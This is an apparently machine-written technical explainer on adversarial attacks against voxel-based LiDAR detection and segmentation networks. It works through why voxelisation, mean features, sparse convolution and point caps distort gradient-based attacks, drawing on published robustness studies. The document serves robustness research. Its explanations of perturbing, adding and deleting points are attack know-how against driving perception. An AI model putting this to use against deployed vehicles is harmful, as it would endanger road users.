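# Adversarial attacks on voxel-based 3D point cloud networks, and why voxelisation breaks naive gradients

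## What is a voxel-based point cloud network, and what does it mean to attack one?

A voxel-based point cloud network is a neural network that first sorts a set of 3D points into a regular grid of small boxes, or voxels. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use such networks for object detection, which puts a 3D box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist, and for semantic segmentation, which gives every point a class, such as road, building or vehicle. An adversarial attack is a small change to the points, computed to make the network's output wrong. The usual methods come from image recognition, where the attacker follows the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels. The grid complicates these methods because a point that moves may land in a different voxel.

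Most of the points come from LiDAR sensors, which send out laser pulses and measure the distance to whatever reflects them. Each detected reflection becomes one row in a list, with x, y and z in metres and usually the strength of the reflection. The order of the rows has no meaning, and the spacing between points varies. A car may have hundreds of points when it is close to the sensor and only a handful when it is far away.

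*VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) estimates that a typical scan has about 100,000 points. PointNet, an earlier network that works directly on the list of points, had trained on about 1,000 at a time, and Zhou and Tuzel considered that it would need too much memory and computation at a hundred times that size. A grid makes the problem more manageable because it gives the data the regular layout that convolutional networks need and makes neighbours quick to find. *Voxel R-CNN* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2020) points out that adding −1, 0 or 1 to each of a voxel's three indices gives all 26 voxels around it, whereas a network that works on loose points has to search for the nearest ones.

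### Voxelisation step by step

A detector normally begins by cropping the scene. For cars, VoxelNet keeps a region 70.4 m deep, 80 m wide and 4 m high. Voxelisation then takes four steps, which Choy, Gwak and Savarese (2019), in *4D Spatio-Temporal ConvNets*, set out as a short algorithm for graphics processors:

1. Divide each point's coordinates by the voxel size.
2. Round down, which gives three integers, the index of the point's voxel.
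3. Turn each index into a hash key and keep only the distinct ones. These are the occupied voxels.
4. Give each occupied voxel a feature vector.

A point $p_i$ goes to the voxel with index $c_i = \lfloor p_i / v \rfloor$, where $v$ is the voxel size along each axis. For example, if voxels measure 0.05 m horizontally and 0.1 m vertically, a point at (12.34, −3.21, 0.87) m has quotients (246.8, −64.2, 8.7), which round down to (246, −65, 8). Moving the point 2 cm along x, to 12.36 m, raises the first quotient to 247.2 and puts the point in the next voxel. Moving it 2 cm the other way leaves the index unchanged. The rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which is the first obstacle to computing useful gradients.

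Most of the grid stays empty. VoxelNet's voxels are 0.2 m wide and 0.4 m high, so its region for cars holds 352 × 400 × 10 of them, about 1.4 million. *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) uses the same voxel size and reports 5,000 to 8,000 occupied voxels per scan, around half a percent of the grid. Later work often uses finer grids. *AEPF*, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR features, feeds its 3D network a grid of 1600 × 1408 × 40 voxels, about 90 million, though a scan still has on the order of 100,000 points.

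Implementations also cap the contents of the grid to save memory. For car detection, VoxelNet keeps at most 35 points per voxel, chosen at random if the voxel contains more. A point in a crowded voxel may therefore have no effect on the output of a given run.

### From points to voxel features

The simplest feature is the mean voxel feature, the average of the points in the voxel. For a voxel $V$ that holds $N_V$ points it is

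$$f_V = \frac{1}{N_V} \sum_{p_i \in V} p_i .$$

According to *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022), most implementations of leading voxel-based detectors start this way. Choy and colleagues' even simpler algorithm keeps the features of only one point from each voxel.

VoxelNet learns its features instead. It starts with seven numbers for each point: its three coordinates, its reflectance, and its offset along each axis from the mean of the points in its voxel. A small neural layer, the same for every voxel, turns these numbers into a longer vector. The encoder then takes the entry-by-entry maximum of these vectors over the points in the voxel and appends the result to each point's vector. After two such layers, a final layer and one more maximum produce a single vector of 128 numbers per voxel. Only the points that hold the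 largest value in some entry determine the result of a maximum, while an average gives every point the same weight.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to pillars, which are voxels that span the full height of the scene and measure 0.16 m on a side. Each point carries nine numbers, the seven above plus its two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. The network applies one layer to each point and takes the maximum over the points in each pillar, which gives 64 numbers per pillar. It then writes these numbers back to the pillar's place on the ground plane. This produces an image-like grid seen from above, with 64 channels instead of three colours, which ordinary 2D convolutions can process even though about 97% of the pillars are empty.

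### Sparse convolution

A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood. In the notation of Choy and colleagues, a dense 3D convolution is

$$x^{\text{out}}_u = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}(K)} W_i \, x^{\text{in}}_{u+i} \quad \text{for every voxel } u,$$

where $\mathcal{V}(K)$ lists the offsets inside a cube of edge $K$ (27 of them for $K = 3$) and $W_i$ is the weight matrix for offset $i$. VoxelNet works like this, and spends most of its effort on multiplying zeros. Lang and colleagues give its running time as 225 ms per scan, too slow for a moving car.

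A sparse convolution has the same weights but runs over two lists of active voxels, $\mathcal{C}^{\text{in}}$ for the input and $\mathcal{C}^{\text{out}}$ for the output:

$$x^{\text{out}}_u = \sum_{i \,:\, u+i \in \mathcal{C}^{\text{in}}} W_i \, x^{\text{in}}_{u+i} \quad \text{for } u \in \mathcal{C}^{\text{out}} .$$

Leaving empty inputs out of the sum doesn't change the result, since they would contribute zero. The choice of $\mathcal{C}^{\text{out}}$ matters more because it determines whether the grid stays sparse. If every voxel with an active neighbour becomes active, one occupied voxel turns into 27 after a first layer with $K = 3$ and 125 after a second, so the grid quickly fills up. *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten, 2017) avoids this with the submanifold convolution, in which an output voxel is active only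 if the input voxel at the same place is. Empty space then requires no computation, and the set of active voxels stays the same from layer to layer until the network coarsens the grid.

Yan and colleagues brought both submanifold and ordinary sparse convolutions into object detection with their network SECOND. It runs two blocks of submanifold layers, each ending in an ordinary sparse convolution that compresses the vertical axis. It then flattens the result into a dense top-down map and applies 2D convolutions. They report that training is about four times faster than with dense 3D convolution, and inference about three times faster.

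The saving matters for attacks because it means that the input determines which sums the network computes, as well as the numbers that go into them. A dense network computes the same sums for every input, but in a sparse one they depend on both lists of active voxels, which follow from where the points lie. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, therefore class sparse convolution networks as "adaptive", meaning that their architecture depends on the input.

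### The networks in question

Four detectors recur in the attack literature. SECOND and PointPillars predict boxes in a single pass. The 2018 version of SECOND used VoxelNet's learned encoder and 0.2 m voxels, but Zhang and colleagues attack a version with a default voxel of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 m, so the name alone does not tell the reader the voxel size. PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN add a second stage that refines the first boxes. *PV-RCNN* (2020) describes a first stage that also gathers voxel features at a small set of keypoints, which keep their exact positions, and a second stage that refines each box using the features of nearby keypoints. Deng and colleagues found that the step from voxels to keypoints took about half of PV-RCNN's running time. Their Voxel R-CNN refines boxes from voxel features alone and processes 25 scans per second. They argue that its accuracy shows a detector does not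 need the precise position of every point.

The main alternatives, PointRCNN and 3DSSD, are point-based detectors, which sample and group the raw points without building a grid. The boundary between the two types is not sharp. For example, Deng and colleagues list PV-RCNN as point-based, although its first stage is a sparse voxel network. In their comparison on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR, PV-RCNN reached an average precision of 81.4% for cars of moderate difficulty at 8.9 scans per second, compared with 79.6% at 26.3 for 3DSSD, 75.6% at 10 for PointRCNN, 74.3% at 42.4 for PointPillars and 72.6% at 30.4 for SECOND.

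The two standard networks for segmentation are MinkowskiNet, the sparse convolution network of Choy and colleagues, and Cylinder3D. Cylinder3D replaces boxes with cells in cylindrical coordinates (distance from the sensor, angle and height), which spreads the points more evenly over the cells, as *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) explains. *Point-to-Voxel Knowledge Distillation for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes the rest of the pipeline. A small network computes features for each point, taking the maximum merges these features within each cell, 3D convolutions follow, and a final module converts the cell predictions into point predictions.

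Grids are still the usual choice. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write that grid-based detectors have outperformed the others on KITTI and on the larger driving datasets nuScenes and Waymo. They compare two older models with two recent ones: FocalFormer3D, which combines voxels with a transformer that predicts the boxes, and PillarNeSt, a successor to PointPillars. The models' mean average precision (explained below) on clean data is as follows.

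| Detector | Grid | nuScenes (%) | Waymo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| CenterPoint | voxels | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 35.9 | 58.4 |

Chandorkar and colleagues picked these four models for a robustness study and trained some of them from scratch, so the table is weaker evidence than a public leaderboard. It does suggest that the detectors in most attack papers, especially SECOND and PointPillars, are now well behind the best. There is less evidence for segmentation. Cylinder3D ranked fifth on the SemanticKITTI leaderboard and tenth on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time of the 2023 off-road study, and *NUC-Net* (2025) still builds on a modified version of its voxel network. Researchers are therefore still developing this approach, but this evidence doesn't establish which design is ahead.

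### Adversarial examples and gradient steps

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from a genuine one but causes the network to give a wrong answer. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

In a white-box attack, as Tao and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, but can, for example, use a transfer attack, which computes the change on another model and applies it to the victim network.

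The basic white-box method needs a single gradient. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) raises the loss with one step,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

which shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever makes the error larger. The method is meant to be fast, and a single step follows the slope only at the starting point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the natural refinement, in which the attacker takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the total change to $\epsilon$.

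Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this refinement. Zhang and colleagues credit it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where the search for the most damaging change is the inner half of a training procedure: the attack maximises the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce it. PGD usually starts from a random small displacement. For a point cloud $X^t$ after $t$ steps, and leaving aside a penalty on large displacements, the update in Zhang and colleagues' study is

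$$X^{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\!\left( X^t + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_{X^t} L}{\lVert \nabla_{X^t} L \rVert_2} \right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping works point by point. If a point has reached a position $\hat p_i$ more than $\epsilon$ from its original position $p_i$, it goes back along the straight line between them to

$$p_i + \epsilon \, \frac{\hat p_i - p_i}{\lVert \hat p_i - p_i \rVert_2} .$$

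Zhang and colleagues take 40 steps with $\alpha = \epsilon/30$.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. In the update above, it bounds the straight-line distance each point moves (the $\ell_2$ norm). In the sign method, it bounds each coordinate separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so a point with a 5 cm budget can move 5 cm along all three axes at once, or 8.7 cm in a straight line. Zhang and colleagues' study uses $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.5 to 10 cm. If voxels are 5 cm wide, a 10 cm budget is enough to move a point across two of them.

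### Moving, adding and deleting points

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) started research on adversarial point clouds. It attacked PointNet, trained to classify single shapes from the ModelNet40 collection, by shifting an object's existing points or adding new ones. The attacks could make PointNet output a chosen wrong class in more than 99% of cases. PointNet does not use voxels, so the rounding problem did not arise.

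Xiang and colleagues also found other differences from images. A point cloud has no fixed grid of pixel values, an attacker can add a point anywhere in space, and the usual norms do not apply when the number of points changes. They therefore measured the distance from each added point to the nearest original point. To limit the search, they started the new points at the positions of the existing points that most affected PointNet's output, then moved them by optimisation.

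They ruled out deletion, so that the points would still cover the object's surface. Zhang and colleagues allow it, and adapt all three kinds of attack to detection:

- **Moving** shifts points within the budget by the update given above.
- **Adding** copies the points with the largest gradients and shifts only the copies. On KITTI the attack adds 164 points per scan, with shifts of up to 1 m.
- **Deleting** removes the points whose gradients are largest, over ten rounds, since each removal changes how much the remaining points matter. The attack takes away at most 2% of the cloud.

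Adding, deleting and moving points have different effects on a voxel network's occupancy values, which are 1 for a voxel containing at least one point and 0 for an empty one. Adding a point can only change a voxel from 0 to 1, and deleting a point can only change it from 1 to 0. Moving a point can do both at once, or neither if the point stays inside its voxel. All three attacks assume that the attacker can edit the list of coordinates directly, which gives them more control than someone at the roadside with an object or a laser would have.

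### Measuring the damage

A detector returns boxes, each with a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. For one class, average precision summarises what fraction of the detector's boxes are correct as the confidence threshold is lowered to find more of the objects. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes.

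Detectors differ in their mAP on clean data, so Zhang and colleagues compare them by the mAP ratio, which is the mAP under attack divided by the mAP on clean data. If a detector falls from 70% to 49%, its ratio is 49/70, or 70%. A detector that falls from 50% to 40% has a ratio of 80% and counts as more robust, although its mAP under attack is lower. A lower ratio means a stronger attack. The ratio can exceed 100% if the changed points happen to improve detection.

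Chandorkar and colleagues argue that mAP alone does not show errors such as shifted or badly scaled boxes. They also report a success rate per object. This rate excludes objects the detector already missed on the clean scan, and it counts an attack as successful if the class is wrong or the confidence falls below 0.15. Their rates are therefore not comparable with those of studies that count every missed object.

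Segmentation papers report the mean intersection over union (mIoU), computed over points instead of volumes. The IoU for a class is the number of points that belong to the class and receive its label, divided by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. Suppose a scan has six road points and four car points, and the network mislabels one of each. The IoU is 5/7 for road and 3/5 for car, so the mIoU is 65.7%. If an attack makes the network label two more car points as road, the IoU drops to 5/9 for road and 1/5 for car, and the mIoU to 37.8%. The share of correctly labelled points falls less, from 80% to 60%. The mIoU falls more because it gives the small class the same weight as the large one, so an attack that concentrates on a few cars or pedestrians can lower it sharply while most of the scene keeps its labels.

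## Where does the gradient go wrong when points are sorted into voxels?

Back-propagation finds a gradient by multiplying the derivatives of a network's steps, from the loss back to the input. Voxelisation is the first of those steps, so every gradient on the coordinates must pass through it. Chandorkar and colleagues cite voxelisation as one reason why standard gradient attacks are poorly suited to LiDAR detectors, along with the sparsity of the data and the physics of the sensor, and they test attacks designed for LiDAR instead. Voxelisation causes several problems for the gradient, each with a different effect.

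A little algebra separates what the gradient covers from what it leaves out. Let $P$ stand for the coordinates of all points, $c(P)$ for the list of voxel indices that rounding down produces, and $L(P, c)$ for the loss. If an attack displaces the points by $D$, the loss changes by

$$\underbrace{L(P+D,\, c(P)) - L(P,\, c(P))}_{\text{points move, assignment fixed}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(P+D,\, c(P+D)) - L(P+D,\, c(P))}_{\text{points change voxel}} .$$

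A naive gradient attack back-propagates to the point coordinates while treating voxel assignment and occupancy as fixed, so it estimates only the first difference. Tao and colleagues call this baseline the fast gradient method (FGM). The second difference is zero as long as every point stays in its voxel. Once points cross into other voxels, it can be large and have either sign, and the gradient contains no information about it.

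### Rounding has no useful slope

Take a single coordinate $x$ that lies a distance $s$ below the next voxel boundary. Any forward step $h$ smaller than $s$ leaves the index unchanged, so

$$\frac{\lfloor (x+h)/v \rfloor - \lfloor x/v \rfloor}{h} = 0 ,$$

and the derivative is zero. At the boundary itself the index jumps by a whole unit and no derivative exists. No gradient can therefore reach a point through its voxel index.

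A point can still receive a gradient if its coordinates also appear in the voxel's feature vector, as they do in the LiDAR detectors described above. Networks for indoor scans often leave the coordinates out. In ScanNet and S3DIS, two datasets of scanned rooms, the point features are only red, green and blue values, so the loss depends on the coordinates only through the voxel indices. The first difference in the formula above is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient on every coordinate.

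Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, encountered this problem when they attacked MinkowskiNet on ScanNet and S3DIS. To get any gradient, they had to blend the point features into each voxel with weights that vary smoothly with position. They did this for both their own attack and the baseline, so the baseline they call FGM already includes a partial fix on these two datasets. On SemanticKITTI, a driving dataset whose point features include the coordinates, the baseline doesn't need this fix.

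MinkowskiNet's voxelisation also loses gradient information, because it keeps the features of only one point from each voxel. If the features include coordinates, the derivative of the voxel feature is the identity for the kept point and zero for the others. In a voxel with ten points, nine get no gradient, even though they can still affect the output by moving into another voxel.

### One gradient for every point in a voxel

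Most detectors use the mean voxel feature. If one of the $N_V$ points in voxel $V$ moves by a small vector $d$, the mean moves by $d/N_V$. The derivative of the feature with respect to that point is therefore $1/N_V$ times the identity matrix $I$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_V}{\partial p_j} = \frac{1}{N_V} I, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = \frac{1}{N_V}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V} \quad \text{for every } p_j \in V .$$

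The right-hand side does not depend on $j$, so all points in the voxel receive the same gradient and the attack moves them together. If the attack divides the gradient by its norm over the whole cloud, the factor $1/N_V$ also makes points in crowded voxels move less than isolated ones. Taking the sign of the gradient, or normalising each point's gradient separately, removes that factor, but points in the same voxel still move in the same direction.

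Ten points in a voxel have thirty coordinates, but their mean has only three. If two points move equal distances in opposite directions without leaving the voxel, the mean and the network's output do not change. Chandorkar and colleagues write that the encoder often filters out the point-wise noise that classical attacks produce. Mean features completely filter out noise that averages to zero within a voxel, provided that no point leaves it.

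As long as the points stay in their voxel, moving them all the same way is the best an attacker can do. With a budget of $\epsilon$ per point, the mean can move by at most $\epsilon$, and only if every point moves by $\epsilon$ in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that the identical displacements weaken the attack, because it can't tailor a displacement to each point. This becomes a problem near a voxel boundary, where one point may be 1 mm from the edge and another 4 cm. An attacker would like to hold the first back and push the second, but the shared gradient moves both equally.

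Learned encoders that take a maximum can give points in the same voxel different gradients. If entry $k$ of the voxel feature is the largest value of $\varphi_k$ over the points, where $\varphi_k$ is the output of the small per-point layer, then the gradient of that entry goes to the point with the largest value. That point can differ from entry to entry. VoxelNet and PointPillars also include each point's offset from the mean in its input, which passes some gradient to the remaining points.

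PointPillars gives a rough test of how much individual gradients matter. Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different inputs and attacked each version using PGD with a 10 cm budget. The full version's mAP ratio fell to 7.3%. A version that received only absolute coordinates and intensity, without the offsets from the mean and from the pillar's centre, kept a ratio of 64.3%, which they consider comparable to ordinary voxel-based detectors. Its encoder still takes a maximum, so its points still receive individual gradients, but it was not easy to attack. The shared gradient is therefore probably not the main reason attacks on mean-feature detectors are weak, although this evidence comes from only one detector.

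### What happens at a boundary

Consider a voxel $A$ with $N$ points and mean $m_A$ along the x axis, and the next voxel $B$ with $M$ points and mean $m_B$. A point moves in the positive direction and reaches the boundary between them, at $x = b$. It leaves $A$ and joins $B$, and the two means jump by

$$\Delta m_A = \frac{m_A - b}{N-1}, \qquad \Delta m_B = \frac{b - m_B}{M+1} .$$

The first formula needs $N \ge 2$ and the second $M \ge 1$, because otherwise a voxel empties or a new one appears. Every point in $A$ lies at or below $b$ and every point in $B$ lies at or above it, so neither $m_A - b$ nor $b - m_B$ can be positive. Both means therefore jump in the opposite direction to the point's movement. Neither formula contains the step size, so the jumps do not shrink when the attacker takes smaller steps. The means along the other two axes, and the mean intensity, can jump either way.

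A two-point example shows how this can reverse the effect of an attack. Suppose voxels are 0.05 m wide, two points in the same voxel lie at 0.020 and 0.048 m, and the loss grows with their mean, 0.034 m. The gradient is positive and equal for both points, so the attack moves each by +0.005 m, to 0.025 and 0.053 m. If the voxel assignment stayed fixed, the mean would rise to 0.039 m. But the second point has crossed the boundary at 0.05 m, so re-voxelisation (sorting the moved points into voxels again) puts it in a second voxel, whose mean is 0.053 m. The first voxel keeps only the point at 0.025 m, so its mean falls by 0.009 m instead of rising by 0.005 m.

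Other step lengths give these results (all values in metres):

| Shift of both points | Mean if the assignment stayed fixed | Actual mean of the first voxel | Mean of the second voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 | empty |
| 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.062 |
| 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.067 |

The attack has to move the points 14 mm to bring the first voxel's mean back to where it started, and 19 mm to reach the value that the gradient predicted for 5 mm. Moving only the first point, from 0.020 to 0.030, would also have produced a mean of 0.039 without any point crossing a voxel boundary, but the attack can't do this because the points share the same gradient.

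The reversal is usually milder when a voxel holds more points. If many points fill a voxel evenly from 0 to $v$ and all move forward by $\delta$, the points still in the voxel lie between $\delta$ and $v$. Their mean is $(v+\delta)/2$, which is a rise of $\delta/2$, half of what the gradient indicates. If the points in the voxel behind move forward by the same amount, they fill the gap and the mean does not change. So the gradient overstates the effect of the move in evenly filled voxels, and may give the wrong sign in sparsely filled ones.

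An attacker might avoid the jumps by not sorting the points again, so that the features change as the gradient indicates. Zhang and colleagues point out that the voxels then stay where they were. Sparse convolution uses the positions of voxels as well as their contents, so the network still receives the object's original shape on the grid. A deployed detector also sorts whatever points it receives, so an attack that skips re-voxelisation targets the list of features rather than a scan. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, and found that when they did re-voxelise, SECOND often scored slightly better under attack than on clean scans.

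### How many points cross

If a point is equally likely to lie anywhere in its voxel, a shift of $\delta$ along one axis carries it across a boundary whenever it starts within $\delta$ of the edge ahead. The probability is $\delta/v$. For shifts along all three axes, the point stays only if it stays on each axis, so the share of points that change voxel is

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{\delta_x}{v_x}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\delta_y}{v_y}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\delta_z}{v_z}\right),$$

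as long as no shift exceeds the voxel size. In a 5 cm voxel, 1 cm along one axis gives 20%, and 1 cm along each of the three gives $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. The second case is what a sign step with a 1 cm budget produces. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 cm allows less, from 20% if the displacement follows an axis to 31% if it follows the diagonal. The same calculation for the grids in the attack literature gives:

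| Network or dataset | Voxel size (cm) | Share crossing, 1 cm along one horizontal axis | Share crossing, 1 cm along all three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet on ScanNet | 2 × 2 × 2 | 50% | 88% |
| MinkowskiNet on S3DIS | 5 × 5 × 5 | 20% | 49% |
| SECOND, version attacked by Zhang and colleagues | 5 × 5 × 10 | 20% | 42% |
| PointPillars | 16 × 16 × full height | 6% | 12% |
| VoxelNet | 20 × 20 × 40 | 5% | 12% |

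A voxel's features jump if even one point leaves it, so the share of voxels affected is higher than the share of points that cross into another voxel. If 20% of points cross and their positions are independent, a voxel with five points has a 67% chance of losing at least one, and a voxel with ten points has an 89% chance. Points arriving from neighbouring voxels raise the share of affected voxels further.

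Real points are less evenly spread because they lie on surfaces. Shifting a flat stretch of road up by 5 mm moves all its points into the next layer of voxels if the road lies 4 mm below a voxel boundary, but none if it lies 2 cm below. The average rate can therefore be right for a whole scan but far off for a particular object.

Small random shifts across voxel boundaries do little harm to the network by themselves. Tao and colleagues used random shifts as a second baseline in 2021. On ScanNet the features hold only colour, so a shift can change MinkowskiNet's output only by changing which points are in which voxels. The network's mIoU was 72.2% on clean scans and 71.2% with random shifts of up to 0.5 cm along each axis. If the typical shift was only half of that limit, about a third of the points would still have changed voxel. With a limit of 2 cm, the voxel size, the mIoU dropped to 57.3%,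 and with 5 cm to 15.6%. Tao and colleagues note that once the limit equals the voxel size, every point can leave its voxel and reach any of the 26 around it. Small crossings matter more to an attacker than to the network, because they change the features in ways that the gradient does not account for.

However, frequent crossings do not always defeat a gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the pillars in PointPillars from 8 to 20 cm and attacked each version with a budget of 10 cm. A point moved the full 10 cm along a horizontal axis always changes pillar when the pillars are 8 cm wide. Yet the mAP ratio was 6.8% with 8 cm pillars and 5.0% with 20 cm pillars, with no steady trend between those widths.

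### Voxels that appear and disappear

In a sparse network, a voxel that fills or empties also changes where the convolutions run. To make this explicit, Tao and colleagues rewrite sparse convolution as a sum that runs over the whole grid, with each output multiplied by the occupancy $o_u$ of its voxel:

$$x^{\text{out}}_u = o_u \Big( \sum_i W_i \, x^{\text{in}}_{u+i} + b \Big),$$

where $b$ is a constant that some layers add. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to a point $p$ has two terms:

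$$\frac{\partial x^{\text{out}}_u}{\partial p} = o_u \sum_i W_i \, \frac{\partial x^{\text{in}}_{u+i}}{\partial p} \;+\; \frac{\partial o_u}{\partial p} \Big( \sum_i W_i \, x^{\text{in}}_{u+i} + b \Big).$$

A naive gradient attack treats the occupancy $o_u$ as a constant, which makes the second term zero. This is correct for an infinitely small step, because rounding determines occupancy and so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. But an attack takes finite steps, which can change occupancy from 0 to 1. Giving the second term a useful value requires a smooth substitute for occupancy.

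Tao and colleagues call the result a lagged gradient. The attacker computes the gradient on the network as it runs at step $t$, but the displacement changes which parts of the network run, so the gradient no longer matches the network at step $t+1$. They define the problem for adaptive networks in general, which include image networks with a small gate that selects which layers to skip for each image. A step that changes the gate's selection has the same effect as a step that empties a voxel.

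The gradient misses the effect of activating a new voxel, as the two points from the example show. Suppose a one-dimensional sparse convolution has weight 1 for the voxel itself and weight $w$ for each of its two neighbours. Before the step, only the first voxel is active and its output is $1 \times 0.034$. Its neighbours are empty, so $w$ does not appear in the gradient. After the 5 mm step, the output is $0.025 + 0.053w$. If $w$ is 0.5, the output rises to 0.052, well above the 0.039 predicted from the gradient. If $w$ is −0.5, it drops to about −0.002. The result therefore depends on a weight that had no influence on the direction of the attack. The second voxel, which had no output before the step, now outputs $0.053 + 0.025w$.

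When a voxel empties, it disappears from the sums of up to 26 neighbours in a layer with a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel. Submanifold layers keep the same list of active voxels, so the voxel stays absent until the network coarsens the grid. Coarsening partly offsets this because, if eight small voxels merge into one, the large voxel remains active as long as any of the eight is active.

Voxels with few points are the most likely to lose them all. If each point crosses a voxel boundary with probability $q$, independently of the others, a voxel with $N$ points loses all of them with probability $q^N$. When $q$ is 20%, this probability is 20% for a voxel with one point and 4% for a voxel with two. Distant objects return few points, so the network's structure is least stable there.

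In segmentation, the target can change too. A voxel takes its correct label from the points in it, so the label changes when points of different classes move between voxels. Tao and colleagues' baseline computes its loss by comparing the network's output for each voxel with that voxel's label, so the loss can jump even if the output does not.

It is hard to say how much of the attacker's difficulty comes from the lagged gradient and how much from the jumps in the features. Tao and colleagues found that accounting for changes in occupancy helped their attack much less on SemanticKITTI than on the two indoor datasets. They attribute this to the coordinates in SemanticKITTI's point features, which give the gradient a better path back to the points. If they are right, part of the large gain indoors comes from restoring a gradient that rounding had cut off. The experiments also differ in network,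 voxel shape and sensor, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Do limits on points per voxel add another failure?

Voxel contents are capped because they are stored in a memory block of fixed size, which has room for at most $K$ voxels and $T$ points in each. Zhou and Tuzel set VoxelNet's $T$ to 35 for cars and 45 for pedestrians and cyclists. *End-to-End Multi-View Fusion for 3D Object Detection in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls this hard voxelisation and gives an example with four voxels that hold 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. With $K = 3$ and $T = 5$, the fullest voxel loses one point, and the voxel with four points can be dropped entirely. Because points and voxels are dropped at random, the same scan can give different voxel features from one run to the next, and the detections may jitter.

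The cap on points per voxel affects gradients because any point it excludes has a gradient of zero in that run. In a voxel with 50 points and a cap of 35, each point has a 0.7 probability of being kept, so two runs share on average only 24 or 25 of their 35 points. The attacker therefore computes a gradient for one selection of points, and the detector then uses another. Tao and colleagues treat such random gradients as a known problem, separate from lagged gradients and gradients that vanish through rounding.

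Caps on the number of points per voxel and the total number of voxels also create new jumps. A point that enters a full voxel may push out another that has not moved. Similarly, a newly occupied voxel can take the last free place and so remove a voxel elsewhere in the scene.

Whether any of this happens depends on the settings. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.ops.voxelize*, part of a widely used open-source toolkit, sets default limits of 35 points per voxel and 20,000 voxels. It recommends shuffling the points first because the limit on voxels may drop some. Yan and colleagues reported 5,000 to 8,000 occupied voxels for SECOND's original grid, well below 20,000. In the version with 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels, each voxel has 1/64 the volume of VoxelNet's, so few are likely to hold 35 points. The limit on points matters more for pillars, which collect points over the full height of the scene.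 A PointPillars-style example in OpenMMLab's *Learn about Configs* allows 32 points per pillar.

Caps add a fifth failure, but only where voxels are crowded, and an attacker can reduce the randomness by averaging gradients over several runs. Zhou and colleagues' dynamic voxelisation avoids this failure by keeping every point and every voxel. The other four failures remain because it assigns points by the same rounding. MinkowskiNet keeps one point per voxel, which amounts to a cap of one, so the problem arises in every voxel that contains two or more points.

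### Why smaller steps do not remove a jump

When a gradient attack on an image model overshoots, the usual remedy is a smaller step. Tao and colleagues explain why this works for ordinary networks and fails for adaptive ones. An ordinary network is a continuous function of its input. Some of its parts, such as the maximum, have kinks where the slope changes, but the values on either side of a kink meet. For a smooth function $F$ and a step $h$,

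$$F(x+h) = F(x) + F'(x)\,h + r(h),$$

where the error $r(h)$ shrinks roughly with the square of $h$. Halving the step halves the useful change but cuts the error to about a quarter, so a small enough step will do what the gradient indicates.

If a voxel boundary lies at a distance $s$ ahead, the formula gains a term:

$$F(x+h) = F(x) + F'(x)\,h + r(h) + J \quad \text{for } h \ge s .$$

The jump $J$ does not depend on $h$. A step shorter than $s$ avoids it once, but the attack then takes another step, and another. For a total distance $D$ along one axis, the attacker needs $D/h$ steps, and each crosses a boundary with probability $h/v$. The expected number of crossings is

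$$\frac{D}{h} \times \frac{h}{v} = \frac{D}{v},$$

and the step size cancels. A point that travels 10 cm through 5 cm voxels crosses two boundaries, however finely the attack divides the journey. Second derivatives don't help either, although Tao and colleagues note that they can when a continuous function fluctuates strongly. Like the gradient, they describe the function near the current point, and they are the same whether the next boundary is 2 mm away or 4 cm.

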